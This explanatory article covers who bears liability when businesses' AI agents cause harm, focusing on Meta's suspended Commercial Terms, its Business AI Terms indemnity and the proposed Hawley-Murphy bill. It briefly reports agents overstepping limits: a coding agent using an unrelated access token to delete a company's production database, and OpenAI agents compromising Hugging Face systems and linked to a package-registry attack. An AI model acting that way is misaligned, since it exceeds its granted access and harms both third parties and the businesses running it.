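# Who pays when a business's AI agent does harm: provider contracts and the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

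## AI agents, the companies behind them, and the Dickinson Wright analysis

An AI agent is software that takes a goal and carries out the steps toward it, using tools, accounts and passwords that someone gives it. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write code and place orders. If one of these jobs goes wrong and costs money, some person or company has to bear the loss, because software owns nothing and cannot appear in court. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so lawyers rely on older law (negligence, product liability and anti-hacking statutes) and on the agreement between the business using the agent and the company that supplied it. That agreement is often the first thing to matter, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers.

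In November 2026, the US law firm Dickinson Wright warned in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* that businesses using AI agents faced growing risk from both proposed legislation and provider contracts. On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act (the Hawley–Murphy bill), which would widen the liability of those who build agents and those who run them. One of the biggest AI companies had also drafted terms that made its customers responsible for its AI's mistakes. The bill is still a proposal, and the terms that the firm appears to quote never took effect.

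### What an agent does and who stands behind it

Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part I* defines an agent as a system that interprets an open-ended instruction, breaks the goal into steps and calls on other tools or systems to carry them out. A basic chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools and a memory of earlier exchanges. Some agents ask for confirmation before they act, and others run freely once configured. *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the same agent can also have more freedom on one task than on another.

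An AI agent is nearly useless without access to information, but that access also determines how much damage a mistake can do. Mondaq's *It Reads Your Email, Files Your Claims, And Never Asks Permission* (2026) describes how coding agents have to read source code and credentials, and finance agents have to go through transactions and statements, often with no human approving each step.

Suppose a shoe shop lets an agent answer its customers on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair. The agent looks up the order, checks the return policy the shop supplied and replies. It can also issue the refund if the shop has given it access. The policy allows 30 days, but the agent tells her 60. She brings the shoes back on day 40, and the shop refuses to take them.

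Dickinson Wright identifies four parties behind an agent like this one. A developer built and trained the model. A platform or vendor packaged it as a product and sold it. A business turned it on, gave it credentials and assigned it a task. An employee may have started it, sometimes without the IT or legal department knowing that it existed. In the shop's case, Meta is both developer and seller, and the employee might be whoever looks after the shop's social media. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* points out that marketing teams and outside agencies often hold a company's Meta accounts out of its lawyers' view.

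In other products, the developer and the seller are different companies. In late April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token for PocketOS's cloud service in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the production database. Anthropic was the developer, Cursor the seller and PocketOS the business customer.

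A provider is a company that supplies a model or an agent to businesses under a contract, whether or not it also developed the model. An operator is whoever runs the agent, which can be the shop or an AI company that runs its own agents. The label matters because the Hawley–Murphy bill targets two groups, operators and developers.

Each party controls something the others do not. Meta decides how the model behaves, and the shop has the least insight into that, according to the National Law Review. But the shop writes the return policy that the agent consults and decides whether the agent may pay refunds by itself. Laws that already assign duties by role, such as the EU's AI Act, divide them in roughly this way. According to Mayer Brown, a developer may have to train, test and document a system, while the business deploying it may have to manage its inputs and follow the developer's instructions.

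### Legal liability and contractual reimbursement

The customer with the shoes never agreed to the shop's business terms with Meta, so those terms can't take away her claim against the shop. They also can't stop a state attorney general from bringing a consumer protection case. The law determines whom an injured outsider can sue and whom a state can punish, even if a contract requires one of its parties to reimburse the other.

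Suppose a hundred customers got the same wrong answer and recovered $12,000 from the shop. Their rights would be the same whatever the shop's contract with the provider said, but the contract would affect who bore the loss. If the provider had promised to cover claims arising from the agent's errors, the shop would get its $12,000 back. If the contract left the matter open, the shop could sue the provider under ordinary law but might not win. If the shop had promised to cover the provider, the shop would lose the $12,000, and if the customers also sued the provider, the shop would owe whatever the provider spent on lawyers and damages.

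A promise of reimbursement is also limited by what the party that made it can pay. A shoe shop that promised to cover a provider's $50 million judgment could pay little of it. Criminal convictions cannot be transferred by contract at all.

The shop's $12,000 is an outsider's claim because the people demanding the money are not party to the contract between the business and its provider. A car dealership faced one when its AI sales agent misquoted a price. The customer accepted an offer of $20,000 by email, but when she arrived, the staff told her the deal was off. Blank Rome's *Did I Do Bot* reports that the dealership later honored the price to avoid bad press, so no court ruled on it. PocketOS's deleted database was an own loss, meaning damage that the business customer itself suffers. An own loss may involve no outsider. The business either recovers from its provider or insurer or absorbs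 the damage, so the contract matters far more than it does for an outsider's claim.

Three kinds of clause do most of the work in these contracts.

- An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses and legal costs if someone makes a claim against it. If the shoe customer sues Meta over the wrong answer and the shop has given Meta an indemnity, the shop pays Meta's lawyers.
- A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Meta's general terms of service, which are separate from its business terms, cap its liability at $100 or the amount a user paid it in the past twelve months, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. A user who paid $600 over the year could recover at most $600, however large the loss.
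- A warranty disclaimer is a clause in which the provider declines to promise that the product will work correctly or suit the customer's purpose, often by supplying it "as is". A shop whose agent gets one refund question in ten wrong then has no promise of accuracy to point to.

A disclaimer removes a ground for a claim, and a cap limits how much the customer can recover if a claim succeeds. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which both would matter. A company tells its agent to buy ten chairs at $100 each, but the agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair a thousand times, so the bill is $100,000 instead of $1,000. If the contract capped liability at a year's fees, say $6,000, the company could recover no more than that from the provider. The firm expects customers in this position to argue that the provider was grossly negligent,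 because proving that may let them recover more than the cap.

Providers have their own reasons to want such clauses, even without a new bill. In *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026), a companion piece for young AI companies, Mayer Brown warns that a provider that leaves its agent's limits vague may be held responsible for what the agent does. A court could read a warranty into the contract, or hold the provider to a duty of care that covers everything the agent might foreseeably do. The firm suggests a schedule listing the actions an agent may take, the systems it may enter and the points at which a human must approve, which is much more precise than making the customer responsible for everything.

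Clauses of this sort may not hold even against someone who accepted them. Hill (2026) reports in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* that a senior New York enforcement attorney addressed the issue at a banking industry event on November 18, 2026. The attorney said an agent's terms of service might not fully protect its makers if the agent mishandles a user's money, and mentioned product liability as a possible route for consumers. No court has to follow these remarks, but they came from an office that brings cases.

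### The firm's thesis

Dickinson Wright's article, dated November 9, 2026, appears on Legal 500, a directory of law firms. The firm argues that the law and providers' contracts are moving in opposite directions, with businesses stuck between them. Its example of the law is the Hawley–Murphy bill, which would expose the companies that build agents, and the businesses that run them, to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something. Its example of the contracts is a provider's updated "Commercial Terms", which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

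The summary above the article refers to "major tech providers" rewriting their contracts, but the body describes the terms of only one company, "one of the biggest builders", which the firm does not name. One company's terms cannot support a claim about an industry, and we would need to read other providers' contracts to know whether they are similar. The title of the terms and the phrase "solely responsible" both match a Meta draft that National Law Review had quoted. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta put that draft on hold on November 5. The Legal 500 copy of the article is dated four days later and still describes the terms in the present tense, though the firm may well have written it before the suspension. The timing also does not show that any provider changed its terms because of the bill.

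The idea that the bill and the contract work in opposite directions fits providers better than business customers. The bill would add to what victims and prosecutors can demand from a provider, while the contract would pass some of the cost to the customer. For the customer, both would increase its liability, because the bill would cover operators, which can include the customer, and the contract would leave it with the provider's losses on top of its own. But the overlap is narrower than the article's framing suggests, since the bill is about hacking and the contract wording covers AI mistakes in general. If a shop's agent misquotes a return policy, the shop has a problem with its contract and with consumer law, but the bill would hardly apply.

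The incidents in the article also need careful reading. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It attributes this mainly to an internal research model that resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Independent researchers linked a swarm of OpenAI agents to a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a software package registry. The attack involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to pause signups. OpenAI has said it is investigating. The article also lists more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about its agents' conduct.

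These could become serious claims by outsiders. In the Hugging Face case, though, OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so there was no business customer to whom it could pass the loss by contract. The case is good evidence that agents can break into other people's systems, but much weaker evidence of what a shop or a bank should expect from an agent it rents.

### "The AI did it" as a defense

Dickinson Wright also argues that even under current law, a company gains little by blaming its software. The firm says courts have consistently held that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does.

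The argument starts from agency law, the rules on when one party is responsible for another who acts on its behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore cannot deny responsibility for what the program does, as an employer sometimes can when an employee was acting on private business. Similarly, in contract law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows an "electronic agent" to bind a business to a deal that no human reviewed.

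Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* is less confident and calls legal responsibility in the United States unsettled. It expects courts to look at whether the company that deployed the agent authorized the conduct. Authority might come from an explicit instruction, a permission setting, or a habit of letting the agent do a certain kind of task. It might also come from an outsider's reasonable belief that the agent has the company's backing, or from the company knowingly keeping the benefit afterward. The shoe shop probably loses on either approach, since its customer had good reason to trust a reply from the shop's own account. The two approaches differ when an agent breaks into a stranger's server. Nobody authorized the break-in and the victim never relied on anything, so the operator has an argument under the authority test but almost none under the instrument view.

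The cases Dickinson Wright cites also give weaker support than the word "consistent" implies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about a refund, but the tribunal's rulings apply only to the parties before it, as International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business* explains. In *Mobley v. Workday* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, US federal courts let claims go forward without deciding who should win. Both defendants were AI companies. Workday sells hiring software to employers, and Character Technologies runs its own chatbot. If anything, the two rulings suggest that an injured person can sue the company that made the tool, not just the business that used it, which is better for business customers than the firm's summary of the law implies.

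The defense remains strongest under hacking law, as the firm concedes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking, carries criminal penalties and lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue. But it prohibits *intentional* access without authorization, and a company that did not know its agent was inside someone else's server did not obviously intend that access. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's counterpart to the CFAA, and OpenAI is contesting the case.

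Legal scholars have proposed different ways to close this gap. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI agents have no intentions, responsibility falls on the people or companies in the position of principal, the party the agent acts for (Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* summarizes their essay). Their argument identifies who is responsible but does not by itself establish the intent that a hacking statute requires. Daniel Gervais and John Nay think courts could treat an agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to a company behind the agent, much as courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* lists the factors they would have courts weigh: how far the system went beyond what a human directed, whether it persisted toward its goal despite obstacles,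 whether its design invited trust, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting was. An agent that got around a login to finish its task would score high on persistence. No court has yet adopted this test.

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. A plaintiff would argue that the business deployed an agent without reasonable safeguards when it knew, or should have known, that the agent was risky. Arguing that the agent acted on its own may well backfire, because every published incident makes it harder for the next operator to call such behavior unforeseeable.

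Some states have passed laws that stop defendants from simply blaming the AI. Utah bars a defendant from using AI involvement as a defense, according to Koley Jessen's *Agentic AI and Related Risks*. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) explains that California's Assembly Bill 316 stops those who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology, but they can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the fault. In a dispute over the shoes, Meta could still argue that the shop had supplied an unclear return policy, and the shop could reply that the policy was clear and the model misread it.

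## Meta's October 2026 Commercial Terms and their suspension

Dickinson Wright does not name the provider, but it appears to be Meta, whose draft matches the title and key phrase the firm quotes. The timing also fits, because until early November Meta planned to replace its March 2024 Commercial Terms with the draft.

Each of these matches is weak by itself. Many companies call a business contract their commercial terms, and "solely responsible" is a stock phrase that also appears in Meta's advertising terms from 2024. Together, the matches make Meta by far the most likely candidate, but this is still an inference.

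According to National Law Review, the Commercial Terms govern any business use of Meta's products, including Facebook Pages, product catalogs and WhatsApp Business accounts. A shop that had never bought an ad would have come under the new version by answering customers on WhatsApp.

### The AI Features clause

The draft added a section called AI Features. After the warning about mistakes, it stated that customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with" those features "and any resulting content", as quoted by National Law Review. Adweek reported in October that this responsibility extended to features that Meta switches on automatically, according to Search Engine Journal, an online marketing trade publication.

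The wording would have helped Meta most when a customer tried to recover its own loss. Suppose an AI feature redraws a shop's ad and shows a $120 pair of boots at $20. A hundred people order a pair, and the shop honors the price to keep their goodwill, losing $100 a pair, or $10,000 in total. If the shop asked Meta for the money, Meta could answer that the shop had assumed "any and all risks" of the feature.

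If outsiders such as the boot buyers sued Meta as well as the shop, Meta could cite the clause to argue that the shop should bear the cost. But the quoted words include no promise by the shop to pay Meta's lawyers or cover a judgment against Meta. Meta's separate terms for its Business Agents do include such a promise, called an indemnity, so a business using one of those agents would have been subject to both provisions.

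Terms that make a customer responsible for an AI feature it never turned on are much less common than warnings that AI makes mistakes. A business can reasonably take responsibility for a tool it has chosen and tested, but it can't test a feature it doesn't know is running.

It is less clear whether the clause would have covered what an agent does, rather than what it writes or draws. The warning concerns results that may not be "accurate, complete, or suitable", and "resulting content" most naturally means text, pictures and video. A wrong answer about a return policy is plainly content, but paying a $900 refund on a $90 pair of shoes is an action, which nothing in the warning describes very well.

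But the phrase "any and all risks" is broader and could cover the refund. Search Engine Journal, citing Adweek, also describes advertisers as responsible for the changes that AI features make. Some of Meta's tools already do more than produce content. Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) describes Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools, which chooses audiences and adjusts budgets as well as altering ads. Some advertisers had also begun to see Manus, an AI agent that Meta acquired in December 2025, inside Ads Manager, where they run campaigns. If such a tool spent a shop's $3,000 monthly budget in one weekend, the loss would come from the tool's action, not from faulty content.

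Meta seems to have drafted the clause with content in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover almost anything. In a dispute over the ad budget, Meta would rely on the phrase "any and all risks". The shop would reply that the rest of the sentence is about the quality of output, and that courts tend to interpret unclear wording in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. The shop's argument is reasonable, but relying on it would be risky.

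### What the 2024 advertising terms already required

Meta has had a narrower rule for AI-made ads since its Ad Creative Generative AI Terms of May 6, 2024. An advertiser that uses or posts AI-generated content is "solely responsible" for determining whether the output is correct and suitable for public display, according to Search Engine Journal. The duty comes from the advertiser's own action, since someone at the company chooses the content and publishes it after having a chance to review it.

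The difference matters because advertisers have complained of AI changes they never asked for. In the summer of 2025 the clothing brand Snag Tights noticed that AI had altered its ads on Meta's platforms. Its chief executive, Brie Read, told Marketing Brew (*Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative*, 2026) that Meta's tools had made the changes without the brand's knowledge. Read was worried about the law as well as the look of the ads, because a picture of a product that doesn't exist misleads whoever buys it. Curtis Howland of the agency Misfit Marketing described an ad for a patio company in which the AI had stretched the image until grass seemed to grow over the patio.

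Under the 2024 terms, Snag Tights could argue that it had neither used nor posted the altered pictures, since Meta made them and showed them to people. Meta could reply that running a campaign with the tools enabled counts as using them. Under the suspended draft, the brand would have lost most of its argument, because features that Meta itself enabled would also have counted.

In response, a Meta spokesperson told Adweek that advertisers can opt out of individual Advantage+ features at any time in Ads Manager, Search Engine Journal reports. Another told Marketing Brew that tests of AI-altered ads use only a small share of the times an ad appears, and that advertisers can opt out of them in their account settings. Meta turned off the testing for Snag Tights when the company asked.

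Advertisers' experience with the controls has been mixed. Marketing Brew reports that the agency Formada Social found that features it had disabled came back on. Hayley Owen, an executive at the agency Deutsch, compared finding newly enabled features to a game of "Whac-A-Mole". According to Marketing Brew, Meta says that since March 2026 it has applied an advertiser's decision to opt out of Advantage+ creative, the part of the suite that alters ads, to later campaigns. The change may have fixed some of these problems, since at least Snag Tights' trouble began before it.

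An off switch works well for an advertiser that knows the feature is on, but much less well for one that learns of it from a strange-looking ad its customers have already seen. If Meta wants its business customers to take all the risk of a feature, the simplest fix would be to leave it off until they turn it on.

The draft might have kept the older rule about using and posting AI output in a different contract, with the AI Features clause applying alongside it to every business customer. Search Engine Journal reported in October that Meta planned to move the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms into its Self-Serve Ad Terms, the contract for buying ads, to "reduce overlap". The 2024 version of the rule is still in force, so an advertiser that posts an AI-made picture is already responsible for checking it.

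### From preview to suspension

The draft caused trouble for Meta because of a separate paragraph that had little to do with mistakes by AI. It let Meta crawl websites associated with a customer's products or services, using software to visit the pages and collect their contents automatically. Publishers have Facebook and Instagram accounts, and many of them concluded that Meta was taking their journalism without permission. The draft lasted only a few weeks.

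- **Mid-October.** Meta previewed the terms, with a start date of October 30. On October 15 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that lawyers thought the crawling paragraph could support a claim to train AI on news sites.
- **October 16.** Meta took out the word "train" and limited the crawling to its advertising and business products. The new text still allowed Meta to "develop" and "improve" those products, as Engadget's *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping* shows.
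- **October 23.** Meta postponed the start to November 20. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites* reports that only the date changed, and that two days later the British, German and French previews still gave October 30.
- **October 28.** A court in Oslo temporarily barred Meta from enforcing the terms until a full assessment of their legality. Search Engine Journal counts ten media groups behind the case, while Business Standard's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over web scraping* counts 180 media companies. Both may be right, since one group can own many newspapers. Meta promised the same day to consult the industry before going ahead.
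- **October 30.** The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a formal investigation into whether the terms break competition law.
- **November 3.** A court in São Paulo suspended part of the terms for three associations that had sued, according to The Rio Times' *What Meta's New Terms Actually Say*. The associations say the order also requires Meta to keep their members' accounts running without penalty if they refuse the terms.
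- **November 5.** Meta announced that it had paused the updates and that they would not take effect on November 20.

The pause covers the Commercial Terms, the Product Catalog Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. The existing version of each stays in force. Search Engine Journal points out that the ad terms of August 2025 already let Meta crawl an advertiser's website for "research and training" once the advertiser places an order, so the pause protects publishers less than it may seem. The Commercial Terms of March 2024 contain no crawling paragraph.

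Later in November, Meta published *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026), which describes a consultation in three phases. Meta plans to listen to objections, revise the text, and then discuss the revised terms with publishers, other stakeholders and regulators in early 2027, before any rollout. It gives no start date for the new terms, but on this schedule they could not take effect before early 2027.

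### Why the suspension says little about AI liability

Meta says it paused the terms after hearing concerns from news publishers and others about how the updates applied to its web crawlers. It does not mention responsibility for AI mistakes in its explanation. Meta has begun the consultation with briefings for news publishers and industry groups, and it plans to release an explanatory document with the new terms.

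Outside complaints were also about crawling. According to Engadget's *Meta is delaying its controversial new business terms amid scraping concerns*, the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for North American publishers, objected that its members would have to support competing products without being paid. The World Association of News Publishers asked Meta to honor robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit. Senators Adam Schiff and Marsha Blackburn wrote to Meta asking it to withdraw the terms.

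A few people objected to the AI Features clause. Adweek reported on it, and National Law Review mentions industry analysts who said it turned accountability "upside down". But no court or regulator seems to have acted on that complaint. According to Business Standard, the CMA's stated concern was that Meta might be imposing unfair conditions on "news publishers and other content businesses". Its investigation covers both the current and the proposed terms, so it could in principle include the liability wording, though nothing the CMA has announced suggests that it will.

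Meta suspended the AI Features clause because it was in the same document as the crawling paragraph, so the suspension is not evidence that Meta has given up the clause. Meta could satisfy every publisher on its list and still bring the clause back word for word, or it could soften or drop the clause in the revision. The businesses with the most reason to object, such as shops that let Meta's AI talk to their customers, are not among those Meta has described briefing so far.

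### Does continued use count as consent?

Suppose Meta brings the clause back in 2027, and the shoe shop keeps answering customers through WhatsApp without reading it. Meta would say that the shop has agreed, because under the Commercial Terms of March 2024 a business that keeps using Meta's products "after any notice of an update" accepts the update. ConductAtlas' *Policy updates binding on continued use* (2026) finds this type of continued-use clause at 284 of the 343 platforms it lists. A business that disagrees has to stop using Meta's products for commercial purposes, which few shops can afford to do.

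US contract law does not always treat silence of this kind as agreement. The leading case is *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Talk America added an arbitration requirement and a ban on class actions to its customer agreement, then posted the new version on its website without telling customers. When a customer named Douglas filed a class action, the company tried to force the dispute into arbitration, and the court refused. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026), by an intellectual property lawyer whom a journalist had consulted about the draft, applies the case to Meta.

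The court treated the revised agreement as a new offer, which would become a contract only if Douglas accepted it. He could not accept terms he had never heard of. His continued use of the service showed that he wanted the service he already had under the old agreement, not that he accepted the new terms.

Meta has a good answer to this. Unlike Talk America, which gave no notice, Meta announced its update in its Business Help Center and published previews before the start date. The shop had also agreed in the existing contract that using the products after notice would count as acceptance. If Meta could show that a message about the update reached the person who runs the shop's account, *Douglas* would help the shop very little.

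The shop would then have to argue over whether the notice was adequate. In its October notice, Meta said it was merging its documents to "reduce overlap" and did not mention crawling or training, according to Search Engine Journal. Someone who read only that could easily have thought the whole update was routine. The lawyer in Legal 500 thinks that a general announcement may not be enough when the most important change is deep inside the document, and that a customer could argue that such a change requires specific consent, for example through a separate checkbox. The lawyer was writing about crawling, but a clause that makes the customer bear all the risk of someone else's AI seems just as important to a shop.

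This goes further than *Douglas*, which concerned a customer who had no notice at all. The lawyer also concedes that Meta's argument from continued use "can work", and does not know exactly how Meta notified its customers. Matt Topic, a media lawyer, told Nieman Lab that nobody can be sure a court would enforce the crawling paragraph, but that publishers should assume one will. A shop would be wise to assume the same about the liability clause.

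If an outside agency runs the shop's account, the notice might go to a contractor who deletes it, and the owner would never see it. Meta would probably argue that notifying the person the shop chose to manage its account was the same as notifying the shop. The owner would deserve more sympathy than one who ignored the message, but would not necessarily have a stronger legal case.

None of this affects the October draft, because Meta paused it before it took effect and nobody accepted it by staying on the platform. The next version will probably be harder to challenge, because Meta has promised to notify account holders and give them time to review new terms before they start, which Talk America failed to do. If Meta's explanatory document describes the AI Features clause plainly, the shop will struggle to claim surprise. If the document covers only crawlers, the shop could argue that it drew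 attention away from the AI Features clause.

If the shop persuaded a court that it had not consented to the new terms, the old ones would still apply, including the 2024 rule on AI-made ads if the shop uses those tools. The shop would escape the promise to bear "any and all risks", but to recover the $10,000 it lost on the mispriced boots, it would still have to show that Meta owed it something.

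## Meta's terms for Business Agents and Moltbook

A shop that lets Meta's AI talk to its customers accepts another contract, the Business AI Terms. In it, the shop promises to cover Meta's losses if someone brings a claim over the agent, which the suspended AI Features clause did not require. Meta's November pause does not appear to have affected these terms.

### What the Business Agent does and costs

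Meta began testing the product in October 2024 under the name "Business AI", which is probably where the terms get their name. Neowin's *Meta rolls out Meta Business Agent globally on WhatsApp, Instagram, and Messenger* lists India, Mexico and Brazil as the test markets. On June 3, 2026, Meta renamed it Meta Business Agent and announced a worldwide expansion.

The agent works on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. According to Meta's *Be There for Every Customer With Meta Business Agent* (2026), it can answer questions about the business, recommend products, book appointments, qualify sales leads and close sales. More than a million businesses were already using it on WhatsApp and Messenger at launch, though Reuters' *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026) describes these as earlier chatbot versions. The new product can also act for a business, so it can book the wrong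 appointment as well as give the wrong answer.

A small shop can turn the agent on inside the WhatsApp Business app, if Meta has opened it to that account and country. A larger company can build its own version on the Meta Business Agent Platform and connect it to its order system. This version is the "primary responder", which replies to customers first and hands over to staff when needed. Meta's *Meta Business Agent Platform overview* (2026) excludes finance, health, government, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimony services. These exclusions cover several industries where a wrong answer could be very expensive, but they don't cover a business such as a shoe shop.

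The agent was free at first, and Meta said paid subscriptions would follow. Since August 1, 2026, businesses on the platform have paid $2 per million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads or writes. A typical message uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, so it costs 4 to 5 cents, including delivery. Meta's *Upcoming pricing updates for Meta Business Agent, service and utility messages* (2026) estimates that a question about opening hours, with four replies, costs 16 to 20 cents, and that ten replies helping someone assemble a product cost 40 to 50 cents. A shop that had a thousand of the longer conversations in a month would pay Meta about $500 at most.

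### When the terms took effect

Under30CEO, a website for young entrepreneurs, reported that the Business AI Terms would take effect on October 30, 2026. It relied on other outlets' reporting and warned that its source does not reproduce the contract.

October 30 is almost certainly the start date for the Commercial Terms. National Law Review gives that date for them and separately describes the Business AI Terms as already requiring an indemnity. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*, Meta's October notice about merging its contracts involved the Commercial Terms, the Product Catalog Terms and two sets of ad terms.

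The Business AI Terms were also in use months earlier. *Meta Business AI went global*, a Creeta post from June 2026, cites them. 360dialog, which resells WhatsApp services, says in its setup guide *2. Enable your agent* that the agent stays locked until the business accepts the terms. The guide already included this step in August, so a business that launched an agent through 360dialog that month had agreed to them.

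Creeta's post covers what the agent may do with chats and data but does not mention the indemnity, so it doesn't show whether the June version included it. But the reports on Meta's October changes don't mention Meta adding an indemnity, so it very likely dates from the summer or before.

Meta's November pause covers four documents, which do not include the Business AI Terms. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* and TradingPedia's *Meta Delays Rollout of Planned Commercial Terms Revision* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, give the same list. On November 24, more than two weeks after the pause, 360dialog still told businesses in its guide to accept the Business AI Terms first. The AI liability still applied to anyone running a Business Agent, though a shop owner who read that Meta had paused its new terms could easily have concluded that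 it was gone.

The shop would also find it harder to dispute consent here than under the Commercial Terms, where Meta relies on continued use. On the platform, someone has to open Meta's business settings and accept the Business AI Terms for each WhatsApp Business account. 360dialog's *Onboarding options* notes that an AI tool helping with the setup can't do this step. The person who accepts may work for an outside agency, and the shop could argue that the agency had no authority to make such a promise. But the shop would have trouble rejecting the contract after letting the AI agent answer its customers for months.

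### Clause by clause

**Indemnity.** The customer must indemnify Meta, its affiliates, employees and agents against claims, losses and expenses, including attorneys' fees. According to National Law Review, the indemnity covers anything arising from the customer's use of a Business Agent or from content the agent generates.

On this wording, the shop would owe Meta the cost of a claim that arose from its use of the agent, even if the shop did nothing wrong. For example, it would owe the cost if it gave the agent a clear return policy and Meta's model misread the policy.

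Meta's business customers had already made a more general promise in the Commercial Terms of March 2024, which require them to indemnify Meta for claims "related to your services, actions, content or information" on its products, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *User indemnification of Meta for third party claims*. ConductAtlas finds similar clauses at 225 of the 343 platforms it tracks. Under Meta's 2024 wording, a shop could at least argue that a reply written by Meta's model was not the shop's own content or action. The Business AI Terms leave little room for that argument because they name the agent and its output.

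**Excluded losses.** Meta does not owe the customer lost profits, lost revenue, or consequential, special, indirect, incidental or punitive damages, to the fullest extent the law permits. Consequential damages are losses that follow indirectly from a failure, such as lost sales to a buyer who never comes back. The list does not mention direct damages, which are immediate losses such as the price of a service that did not work.

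This clause matters most for a business's own losses. According to Creeta, the terms allow the agent to add, change or delete data in the business's systems if the connection permits it. If a shop's agent deleted 300 unfilled orders worth $27,000, the shop would lose revenue, which is on the list. The shop might argue that the cost of restoring the records, perhaps a few thousand dollars for a contractor, is a direct loss, but Meta could dispute that.

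The draft Commercial Terms that Meta paused would probably have made customers responsible for content that partners and contractors handled on their behalf. National Law Review places this duty in those terms. Under30CEO places responsibility for contractors in the Business AI Terms, but it seems to have merged the two contracts, which National Law Review separates.

A shop gains little from this. If an agency writes the agent's instructions and gets the return policy wrong, the indemnity still applies because it covers the shop's use of the agent. The shop could try to recover the money from the agency, but that would depend on the contract between them.

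**Monitoring and crawling.** Creeta reports that when an employee takes over a chat, the agent stops replying but may continue to observe the conversation. A customer who thought only a person was reading her messages might sue both the shop and Meta for violating her privacy. Meta would argue that this claim also arose from the shop's use of the agent, even though Meta decided to keep the agent monitoring the chat. The terms also let Meta crawl web pages, but only those the business supplies. This permission is much narrower than the crawling paragraph that publishers opposed in October.

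### A wrong answer about refunds

Suppose that in the shoe shop example, a hundred customers recover $12,000 over the agent's wrong answer about returns. The state attorney general also brings a case against the shop for misleading consumers, and the shop pays a $25,000 penalty and $15,000 to its own lawyers. Some of the customers sue Meta too, because it supplied the agent. Meta spends $40,000 on lawyers and gets the claims dismissed.

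The shop could defend itself against the customers by pointing out that Meta labels the agent's replies as AI-generated, and that Meta's *About business chats using AI from Meta* (2025) tells consumers that answers may be inaccurate and "do not guarantee any particular outcome". This is a weak defense. A customer can learn from the label that AI wrote the reply, but not that the shop might refuse to honor it, and few people will look up the longer warning before returning a pair of shoes. The defense is also hard to reconcile with the ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot.

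The warning would probably not help much against the attorney general either. Under30CEO notes that federal guidance on advertising holds businesses responsible for their claims, no matter who or what wrote them.

Meta then bills the shop $40,000 for its defense. Although Meta won its case, the shop owes more for that defense than it paid all hundred customers. National Law Review gives nearly the same example of a misstated refund policy and warns that the business may face the claim directly and also owe Meta a defense.

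The shop has now paid $92,000. If bad publicity also cost it $30,000 in sales, the terms exclude that as lost revenue. The shop could argue that the $12,000 was a direct loss, because it had to pay customers as an immediate result of the agent telling them the wrong thing. Meta would call it indirect and add that the shop knew the agent could make mistakes. The clearest direct loss is what the shop paid for the conversations, about $50 for a hundred conversations of ten replies each.

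| Item | Amount | Who pays under the Business AI Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' refunds | $12,000 | Shop, unless it can show a direct loss that Meta owes |
| State penalty | $25,000 | Shop |
| Shop's lawyers | $15,000 | Shop |
| Meta's lawyers | $40,000 | Shop, through the indemnity |
| Lost sales | $30,000 | Shop, because the terms exclude lost revenue |

Without the indemnity, Meta would have paid its own lawyers, and the shop's total would have been $82,000 instead of $122,000. The indemnity matters much more if Meta loses, because Meta has more money than the shop and plaintiffs have good reason to sue it.

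The shop could challenge the bill. According to National Law Review, whether the indemnity is enforceable will depend on the contract's wording, the type of claim and the applicable law, but it advises businesses to plan as though a court will enforce it. The shop would have a stronger case if the attorney general had penalized Meta for exaggerating the agent's accuracy in its marketing, because that claim would arise from what Meta told businesses, not from how the shop used the agent.

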